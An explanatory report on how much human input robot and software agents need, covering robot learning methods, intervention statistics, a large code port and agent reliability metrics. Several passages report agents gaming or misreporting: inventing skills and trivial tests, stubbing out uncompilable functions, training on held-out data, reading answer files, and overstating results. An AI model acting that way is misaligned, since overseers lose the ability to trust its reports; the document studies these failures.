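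The related model π∗0.6 was trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, according to Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025). That is a lot for robotics, though 10,000 hours is only a little over a year of continuous time.

Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The model had trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly a hundred other homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In the new homes, the robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, though they sometimes failed. Many of the objects were also new to the model, but the robots and the general kinds of chore were familiar. The model did better when it was trained on more homes.

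A model that only copies demonstrations has trouble once it makes a mistake. If the gripper drifts a centimetre from the path a demonstrator would have taken, the cameras show a scene slightly different from the training data. The next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors build up.

Even moving the objects can cause failure. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI, on a simulated task from the widely used LIBERO benchmark. The robot has to find a grocery item and put it in a basket. Each condition had 100 trials.

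| Change from the usual layout | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 96% | 97% |
| Each object placed at random within a 20 cm square | 78% | 90% |
| Item and basket swapped | 15% | 26% |
| Item swapped with other groceries | 20% | 10% |
| All of these changes | 20% | 20% |

The objects, room, task and robot stayed the same. Both models had trained further on LIBERO's own demonstrations, in which the objects barely move, so a model could score well by reaching for the usual place. π0.5 had much more varied training for its home tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence about narrow demonstrations than about VLAs in general, but a buyer would have seen only the 96% score.

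The best VLA scored only 49.2% on RoboLab-120, a broader set of robot tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026). Start-ups have begun testing humanoid robots in homes, but experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

### Practising with corrections

A robot can improve on human demonstrations by practising. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced in 2024, trains a robot this way on one task at a time. An operator first gives about 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a small network to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

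Robots trained in this way inserted computer parts, assembled furniture and whipped a block out of a Jenga tower. They reached success rates close to 100% after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, about twice the average rate of robots that only copied demonstrations. Each task was new to the robot when training began. But the finished policy does only one task in one set-up, and the robot has to start training again for a new task.

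Sergey Levine, who leads the Berkeley laboratory behind HIL-SERL, also co-founded Physical Intelligence, as The Robot Report notes. The company's later method, RECAP, applies a similar idea to a large VLA that already knows many tasks. The resulting model is π∗0.6. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Developers train the model further on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
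3. People judge whether each attempt succeeded.
4. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
5. Developers use these estimates to mark the better actions and retrain the model. They can then repeat the process from step 2.

The marks solve a problem with long tasks. If a robot folds a shirt badly after thousands of movements, the final verdict doesn't identify which movement was at fault. RECAP therefore takes 1 off the reward for every step and a large amount for a failed attempt. The value V of a situation is then minus the expected number of steps left. The *advantage* A of an action compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

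A = (rewards over N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

During practice, N is 50. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. Then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 420, then A = −50 − 420 + 400 = −70, which means it is 70 steps behind.

Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually puts about 40% of the practice data in the positive group. The model trains on both groups, so it also learns from its failures. During deployment, it always receives the positive label. Amin and colleagues label every human correction positive, which assumes that operators always correct well.

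The published results include the number of practice episodes but not the hours. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the hours, assuming each episode lasted the task's full time limit. The estimate leaves out the time people spent resetting the scene.

| Task | Episodes without correction | Episodes with correction | Share corrected | Estimated robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 0% | 33 hours |
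| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 39% | 102 hours |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 38% | 320 hours |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | 51% | 47 hours |

A corrected episode may contain one brief correction or several long ones, so these shares don't measure how much of the work the operators did. The box figures are also uncertain, because an appendix describes the uncorrected episodes as demonstrations.

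After practice, the model succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts at every task except varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Compared with a model that had only demonstrations of the task, it completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour and failed about half as often. On T-shirts, practice without any corrections raised output by 50%, so corrections aren't always necessary, but the robot was already good at folding T-shirts when it started.

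Human corrections mainly help a robot fix large mistakes and learn solutions it would not find on its own. RECAP gives the robot no extra reward for exploring, and relies on random variation in its movements and on human operators to discover new solutions. Operators are less useful for making a robot faster, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts are inconsistent.

The evidence on removing one particular mistake is less clear. Amin and colleagues laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. In the main text, they attribute this entirely to reinforcement learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

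The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, though Amin and colleagues give no success rate for the laundry. Every task in these tests had demonstrations, and all the practice took place on the same kind of two-armed robot. Amin and colleagues say the system is not fully autonomous, because people still judge the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

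### Writing programs and rehearsing them

A third approach moves most of the practice into a simulator, where resets take no effort. Goldberg's group at Berkeley calls its version "Agentic Robotics". In the group's system, Graph-as-Policy (GaP), language-model agents write a robot's control program and test it in simulation. Chen and colleagues designed GaP for work such as packing groceries, where the robot and workspace stay the same but the objects vary in shape and position.

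People supply a description of the task, a model of the workspace and robot, 3D models of all the objects and the range of positions in which they may appear. They also provide a library of 51 skills for jobs such as recognising objects and planning a grasp. GaP then takes these steps:

1. One agent divides the task into parts, and other agents choose and connect skills for each part. The result is a graph, in which each node does one job and passes its output to the next.
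2. Software checks that the connections make sense, so that a node expecting a position doesn't receive an image.
3. The program runs in many simulated scenes with the objects in different positions.
4. Agents look for the causes of failures and change the program. They might adjust a setting or swap one skill for another.
5. The system tests each change on 100 new simulated scenes and rejects it if the robot becomes slower or less reliable.

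Separate agents write and test the program because coding agents sometimes "cheat" by inventing skills that don't exist or setting themselves trivial tests of success, as Chen and colleagues found. The finished program runs on the robot without any agents.

In the popcorn task, the robot turns on a stove, puts a pan on it, waits, removes the pan and turns the stove off. The first program succeeded in only 33% of simulated trials, mostly because the gripper missed the pan. The agents combined two ways of planning a grasp, told the vision system to look for the handle and adjusted where the robot set the pan down. The success rate rose to 94% in simulation, and the program worked in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot. Each round of changes took about 15 minutes, and the whole process took up to 150 minutes. Generating a program cost about a cent in model fees.

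On the grocery task that the VLAs had failed, GaP succeeded in 93% to 97% of simulated trials, however the objects were arranged. A real robot succeeded in all 25 trials of that task and packed 28 of 30 items in another task. GaP had an advantage because it received models of the objects it had to handle and worked in a known workspace. These experiments tested new tasks and new positions, but not new rooms or unknown objects.

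Chen and colleagues also used GaP programs to control other robots. One robot plugged in USB-C cables correctly 121 times out of 130, using force sensors to find the socket. But when it had to fill seven sockets in ascending order, it completed only two of five sequences. In a simulated crate-washing task with two arms, GaP failed 7 times in 150 trials, while a program built by an expert failed twice. GaP was also slow, taking 67 seconds on average to move one real grocery item, compared with an industry standard of about 7 seconds.

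### The rod that fell over

A program can work in simulation and fail on a real robot because the simulator has some physical property wrong, such as weight or friction. Engineers call this the *sim-to-real gap*. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes parcel-sorting robots. The company reports that properties such as texture are hard to simulate, so it collects data from its working robots.

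Berkeley's account of Agentic Robotics, published on 9 November 2026, includes an experiment in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. The Chinese news article *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) reports that the researchers gave OpenAI's Astra a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a physics simulator. In less than an hour, Astra built and refined a simulation of the scene, including how the sponge deforms under pressure. The agents then used GaP to write a control program and improve it in the simulation, and the real robot wiped the rod successfully.

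But in one test, the robot knocked the rod over. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026), a newsletter article based on Goldberg's description, reports that the system had misjudged the rod's mass, which it could not reliably infer from the video.

A simplified calculation shows why the video was not enough. Suppose a rod of mass m stands on a base of width b, and a sponge pushes it sideways at height h. If the rod doesn't slide, it tips when the force F exceeds

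F = m · g · b / (2h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With a base of 4 cm and a push at 20 cm, a 2 kg rod tips at about 2 newtons and a 1 kg rod at about 1. If the simulation assumes 2 kg, a push of 1.5 newtons looks safe, but it would topple a 1 kg rod. A video in which the rod stays upright is consistent with any mass that is large enough. When the rod falls, the heavier masses become implausible.

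The researchers gave the video of the failure to the AI, which worked out what had gone wrong, corrected the simulation and changed the control program. They then tested the robot again. Later rehearsals could use the corrected simulation. The experiment involved a new task and a scene that nobody had modelled by hand, but 张 gives no success rate, so we don't know how reliable the final program was.

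Ambi's use of agents gives a better idea of how often such repairs help. According to Lorica, agents analysed 500 parcel-sorting events and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi tested all three for ten days on working robots in customers' warehouses. Two slowed the robots down. The third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its American fleet. 张 puts the gain at more than 15,000 packages per robot per year, which matches the hourly figure if each robot works about ten hours a day. Without the real-world test, Ambi could easily have installed a change that slowed its robots down.

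### Letting a general model control the robot

Other researchers let a general-purpose model choose the robot's actions while the robot works. According to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), the main reason is that adapting a robot trained on demonstrations to each new task or environment takes a lot of data and engineering. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked the model to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were very good after five iterations.

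Le Fil Robotique reports broader tests of AMP1, a harness for this kind of control. AMP1 scored 85.6% on RoboLab-120 without demonstrations or training for the tasks, while the best VLA scored 49.2%. On real robots, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, and it worked without changes on three set-ups: a single arm, a pair of arms and a mobile robot. This is strong evidence that a robot doesn't always need demonstrations of a task, though general models have learned a good deal about everyday objects from their training data.

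Demonstrations can still help such a model, even when people perform them instead of robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Apprentissage robotique en contexte avec des agents VLM* (2026) reports that with a system called GPT-Policy, videos of people doing a task raised a real robot's success rate without retraining. The videos didn't need labels showing the matching robot movements, but adding examples of those movements helped further on tasks that depend on precise contact.

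### Human effort for one new skill

The table compares the human work each method involved for one skill or set of tasks. A VLA that only copies demonstrations needs no new ones for a familiar chore in another home, but it generally needs new demonstrations to learn a new skill.

| Method and skill | Prepared beforehand | Human work during practice | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, one assembly task | 20–30 demonstrations and a success detector | Supervision and corrections for 1–2.5 hours | Close to 100% |
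| π∗0.6, espresso | Demonstrations of the task (number unpublished) | Corrections in 429 of 843 episodes, plus judging and resets | At least about 90% |
| GaP, popcorn | Task description, workspace and object models | None reported during up to 150 minutes of simulation | 18 of 20 |
| GaP with Astra, wiping | Video of a robot doing the task | Testing the robot and returning the failure video | Succeeded, rate unpublished |
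| AMP1, twelve tasks | Instructions, but no demonstrations | No training for the tasks | 104 of 108 |

These rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks differ in difficulty and nobody has published the total hours people spent on each one. GaP's figures, for example, leave out the time spent measuring a workspace and making 3D models. A factory can spread that work over years of repeating the same task. In a home, people buy new things and leave them in different places, so somebody would have to keep the models up to date, or the robot would have to build them itself, as Astra did for the rod.

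## How much human input remains

People contributed to every robot skill in that table, by demonstrating the task, correcting mistakes or just writing the instructions. Software agents often need less help, and some now work for days on one job. But calling an agent autonomous may mean only that nobody stepped in during the task, regardless of what people prepared for it or built into the system.

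### What people prepare beforehand

In February 2026, the survey *SoK* concluded that fully autonomous discovery of skills "remains rare". Even agents designed to explore typically depended on people to define progress, through a reward, demonstrations or a fixed sequence of tasks. The survey examined 24 systems in detail, and most of the work it covers dates from 2023 and 2024. With one exception, its literature search ended in February 2025. The finding therefore fairly describes an earlier generation, and some newer agents have gone further. The agents on the virtual island, for example, chose their own activities for 30 hours without a reward or a list of tasks.

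Some earlier agents required a great deal of human preparation. Bornemann and colleagues report that Voyager and similar Minecraft agents control their characters through Mineflayer, a 13,000-line JavaScript interface that turns commands into movements. They also report that an agent from the MineDojo project learned from 33 years (about 290,000 hours) of annotated human play.

A log of the agent's actions shows none of this work. If the agent issues a command to mine a block, the log shows the agent's decision, but code that somebody wrote earlier handles the walking, aiming and digging. A count of human interventions would be zero. Comparing agents doesn't reveal the help either if they all use the same interface. It becomes obvious only when someone moves the agent to another game, where the old interface doesn't work and somebody has to write a new one.

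OMNI and ELLM, the two systems that CODE-SHARP outperformed, need less preparation because their agents learn every movement from scratch. But an expert in the game's actions, objects and rules still has to write code that describes the state of the game in words. CODE-SHARP avoids this by reading the game's source code. Its developers supplied a template for skill programs and lists of skill categories, to encourage variety, and of ways to repair a failing skill. Much of this could be reused in other games, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have no source code to read.

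### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for human input during tasks. It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, and its most detailed results concern the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

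Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

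These rates are per turn, and a job can take many turns, so the chance of an interruption is higher over a whole job. If each turn has a 5% chance of an interruption and the turns are independent, a job of 20 turns has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). At 9% per turn, the chance is 85%. Most turns are also short, with a median of about 45 seconds, although the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

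Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In 12% of cases it needed a password or other access, which is little evidence of how competent it is. Interruptions don't always mean that the agent has made a mistake, either. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in others they had enough help to carry on alone or had changed their minds.

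Anthropic also studied almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where approving every step would be impractical. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. But they leave out any review that a customer's staff do later, because Anthropic cannot see it.

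In a newer analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The agent may work alone for some of that time, but an agent that people rarely interrupt can still take up a lot of their attention.

### What a low number of interventions means

The number of times a person corrects an agent depends on the person as well as the agent:

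corrections = mistakes × share noticed × share of those corrected

Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in a session, and the user notices 80% of them and corrects all of those, making 8 corrections. If a better agent makes only 4 mistakes, the same user makes 3.2 corrections on average and leaves 0.8 mistakes in the work. A distracted user who notices 40% of the first agent's mistakes and corrects 80% of those also makes 3.2 corrections, but leaves 6.8 mistakes.

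A low count may therefore mean that the agent is competent, that the user trusts it too much or isn't watching, or that the task is so easy that even a poor agent makes few mistakes. To tell these apart, somebody has to check the finished work for remaining mistakes. People may also help in ways that aren't counted, such as when remote staff advise a car that has no driver to take over.

Anthropic's data on its own employees provide some evidence of competence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone wouldn't have raised the success rate. However, Claude judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The intervention average also seems to cover all sessions, so a shift towards easier work could have lowered it.

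Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. People also have good reason to keep checking an agent that they expect to fail at half of such tasks.

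### A program rewritten in eleven days

Averages are a poor guide to the most ambitious jobs. In May 2026, agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated the whole of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig and suffered from frequent memory errors, many of which are impossible in ordinary Rust code because Rust's compiler rejects them. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, describes the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

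The agents worked in about 50 automated loops. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied their comments. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The first complete draft did not run. After the agents sorted out the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they fixed before moving on to failing tests. They finished when all six versions of the program, built for different computers, passed every test.

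The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the port took about one-sixtieth as much engineering time, if a working year has 230 days and Sumner worked on all 11 days.

Sumner still did a lot:

- Before the agents started, Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old design, and spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude.
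- During the work, Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the loops when they went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder disrupted one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner had the loops forbid those commands. Later, some agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.
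- At the end, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, read much of the code next to the original and decided to merge it.

Sumner's approach was "fixing the process that generates the code instead of hand-fixing the code". One correction to a loop could change the work of dozens of agents, so counting the corrections would understate Sumner's contribution.

People had also done much of the work years earlier. The old program was an example of what the new one should do in almost every situation. Bun's tests, which made more than a million separate checks, worked on both versions because they were written in TypeScript. This guidance meant that the environment was hardly unknown, even though the job was enormous.

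Even these tests missed 19 faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the instruction inside an `assert` check, but the Rust check that replaced it, `debug_assert!`, runs its instruction only in the debug version. As a result, some web pages in the finished program stopped updating properly while developers edited them.

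The port was good enough to use. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version of Bun and has been part of Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) checked an installed copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port.

### Choosing the next experiment

The Bun agents worked on a program whose intended behaviour was already known. Researchers have a goal but must work out which experiments will help them reach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores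 should reflect the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours overall.

Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder and the same limits, at least two on each task. The comparison uses only the best expert attempt at each task:

multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took to reach it, where that score is the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours and the model passes 70 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2.

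Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, roughly equivalent to doing in 17 hours what took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, or about 35 hours down to 9. A run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so recent gains are mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

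Nobody helped the models during a run, but people had chosen the problems and written the code that scored the answers. Designing and building each task took about 30 hours on average. An AI auditor looked for cheating, and people confirmed every case it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. Much real research has neither, so models may do worse there.

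*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A model that plans experiments well may therefore still need a person to decide which problem is worth studying.

### Inventing a method

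In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested agents on a harder task, which was to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique they had to match, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers chose the problem and the standard of success, and the agents had to find a method themselves.

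GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement from the human technique, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars. The agents' written reports also overstated what they had achieved.

The comparison is demanding because the human technique was a published success, and many researchers' ideas never get that far. It also rests on a single technique. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already learned about the technique in training, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found in November that models' research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

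Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's staff also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the work. The same newsletter reports that the best models now win more than 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, at its basic level, though six months earlier they had struggled to win at all.

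One explanation is that agents do best when they can check their own progress. The Bun agents had tests, the *TasteVal* models had scores, and players of a game can see who has won, but nobody can write a simple test for a good article. This doesn't explain the poor results on Epoch's invention task, which also measured success with a number. An agent may be able to measure how well its method works without being able to think of a better one.

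Where no reliable test exists, people still have to judge the result. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audited 21 systems that automate research. Fifteen relied entirely on checks from inside the system, such as a related model or a benchmark score. The other six added checks, such as verifying citations, but could continue without passing an independent test. By contrast, a drug-discovery system called Robin treats a candidate drug as validated only after a laboratory test confirms it. The audit's ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but the agents' overstated reports in Epoch's test show why an outside check matters.

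### Training and schooling

Some of this input arguably shouldn't count against an agent. An engineer who repairs an unfamiliar machine has spent years learning from other people, but we wouldn't normally say the engineer needed help with the repair. If all earlier teaching counted as help, no human could do anything independently. On this view, a language model's general training is like a person's schooling, and we should ask only whether the model gets help after it meets the new problem.

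The usual reply is that preparing an agent for one particular environment is different. If the engineer had a manual for that exact machine, we would learn much less from the repair about how the engineer handles unfamiliar machines. Mineflayer is like that manual because it only helps an agent play Minecraft.

The two kinds of preparation also have different costs. If general preparation takes F hours of human work, each new environment takes another v hours and the agent is used in n environments, then

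human hours per environment = F/n + v

Suppose general training takes 1,000,000 hours of human work (F) and preparing the agent for each environment takes another 500 (v). With 10 environments, the average is 100,500 hours per environment. With 100,000, it is 510, of which 500 are specific preparation. Using the agent in more environments reduces the average hours of general training per environment, but somebody still has to repeat the specific preparation for each one.

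The reply is right about unknown environments, because an environment that people have prepared an agent for is no longer unknown to it. The comparison with schooling holds only if the general training didn't include the task, which is harder to confirm for a model than for a person because a model learns from much more text. Epoch's newer models already knew the technique they were supposed to invent, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to avoid the same problem.

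### What to ask about a report of autonomy

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who chose the goal and decided what counts as success? | An agent may plan well but still need people to choose the problem. |
| What did people build or collect for this environment? | An interface, a set of tests or a strategy in the harness can do much of the work. |
| Could the training data have included the task or its solution? | The agent may be remembering an answer, not finding one. |
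| How often did people approve, correct, answer or restart the agent over the whole job? | A low rate per turn can still mean several interventions per job, and one change can redirect many agents. |
| Who checked the finished work, and how? | Few corrections may mean that nobody was looking, and an agent's own report may overstate its success. |
| How many attempts were there, and which ones count in the result? | The best of several runs makes an agent look more reliable than it is. |
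| How much human work would the next environment take? | This shows whether the agent can handle new places or people have prepared it for one. |

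## How reliable agents are when conditions change

An agent that finishes a task on its own today may fail at the same task tomorrow. Most benchmark scores don't show this, because they report the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single attempt at each. Someone who plans to leave an agent unattended also needs to know whether it will succeed again, whether a small change in conditions will make it fail, whether it can tell when it has probably failed, and how much damage a failure will do.

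### Average success and repeated success

If an agent has to produce a report every morning, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of eight good reports in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Another agent could reach the same 90% average by always succeeding at nine tasks out of ten and always failing the tenth. If the report is one of the nine, the agent completes it on all eight mornings. It also has only a 43% chance of completing all of eight different tasks picked at random. But its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, which is impossible when the failures are random.

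Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

### Four parts of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than average performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics.

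*Consistency* means behaving the same way when repeating a task under the same conditions. One metric for it is outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36, and an even split gives 0. Five failures also give 1, so an agent that can do nothing at all is perfectly consistent.

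*Robustness* means coping with changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a travel-booking agent should book the same flight whether the customer writes "Friday morning" or "Friday AM". Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.

*Predictability* depends on whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its results. After each task, the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the result y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier metric is

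1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 70% scores 0.79. Its confidence is right on average, but the user can't tell from it which results to check. If the agent instead stated 95% for every success and 30% for every failure, it would score 0.97.

*Safety* here has a narrow meaning, which is how rarely and how mildly the agent breaks the rules of its job:

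safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore has a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1%. A company would probably much prefer the minor violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average, so it has the same problem.

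### Results on GAIA and τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons through several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to simulated customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

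Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and data formats the tools used. Another language model checked for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

Two years of new models brought only small gains in reliability, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. In every row below except accuracy, 1 is the best possible score.

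| | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Safety | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The least accurate agent is almost as consistent as the most accurate one, mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks. The most accurate agent's outcome consistency of 0.85 over five attempts means it had mixed results on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks.

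That agent was also poor at judging its own work. It scored 0.81 for predictability, lower than the 0.84 it would have scored by stating 80% confidence every time. In pairs of one success and one failure, it gave the success the higher confidence only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person who reviewed only its least confident answers would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

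Whether the overall gains count as small depends partly on the scale. All 15 agents scored at least 0.84 for robustness as a whole, so that part of the overall score had little room to rise. The gap between the least and most reliable agents looks large when measured by how far they fell short of a perfect 1, which was 0.31 for the least reliable and 0.13 for the most. The evidence of slow progress is stronger for consistency, because smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Perhaps this is because a larger model knows more ways to tackle a task and doesn't always choose the same one.

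High accuracy ensures reliability only when it is close to 100%. An agent with 99% accuracy has an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96. At 80% accuracy the minimum is only 0.36, so two agents with that accuracy can differ greatly in consistency.

The final version of the study also corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of 0 to every task with a mixed result. Agents working on GAIA had been able to read the correct answers in a file and had sometimes gone straight to websites that host them, so the researchers also blocked both routes. They still used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results.

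The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The exact scores are out of date because later models are much more capable, as shown by the jump in *ARC-AGI-3* scores from under 1% to over 60%. We don't know whether these later models are also more consistent, because few tests repeat the same task often enough to tell.

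### Why long tasks need a low failure rate

Agents also fail more often on longer tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed at a given rate. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

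Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The longest task it can complete 99% of the time is

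T₉₉ = T₅₀ × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ T₅₀/69

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this is about nine minutes.

The model fitted METR's early data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes.

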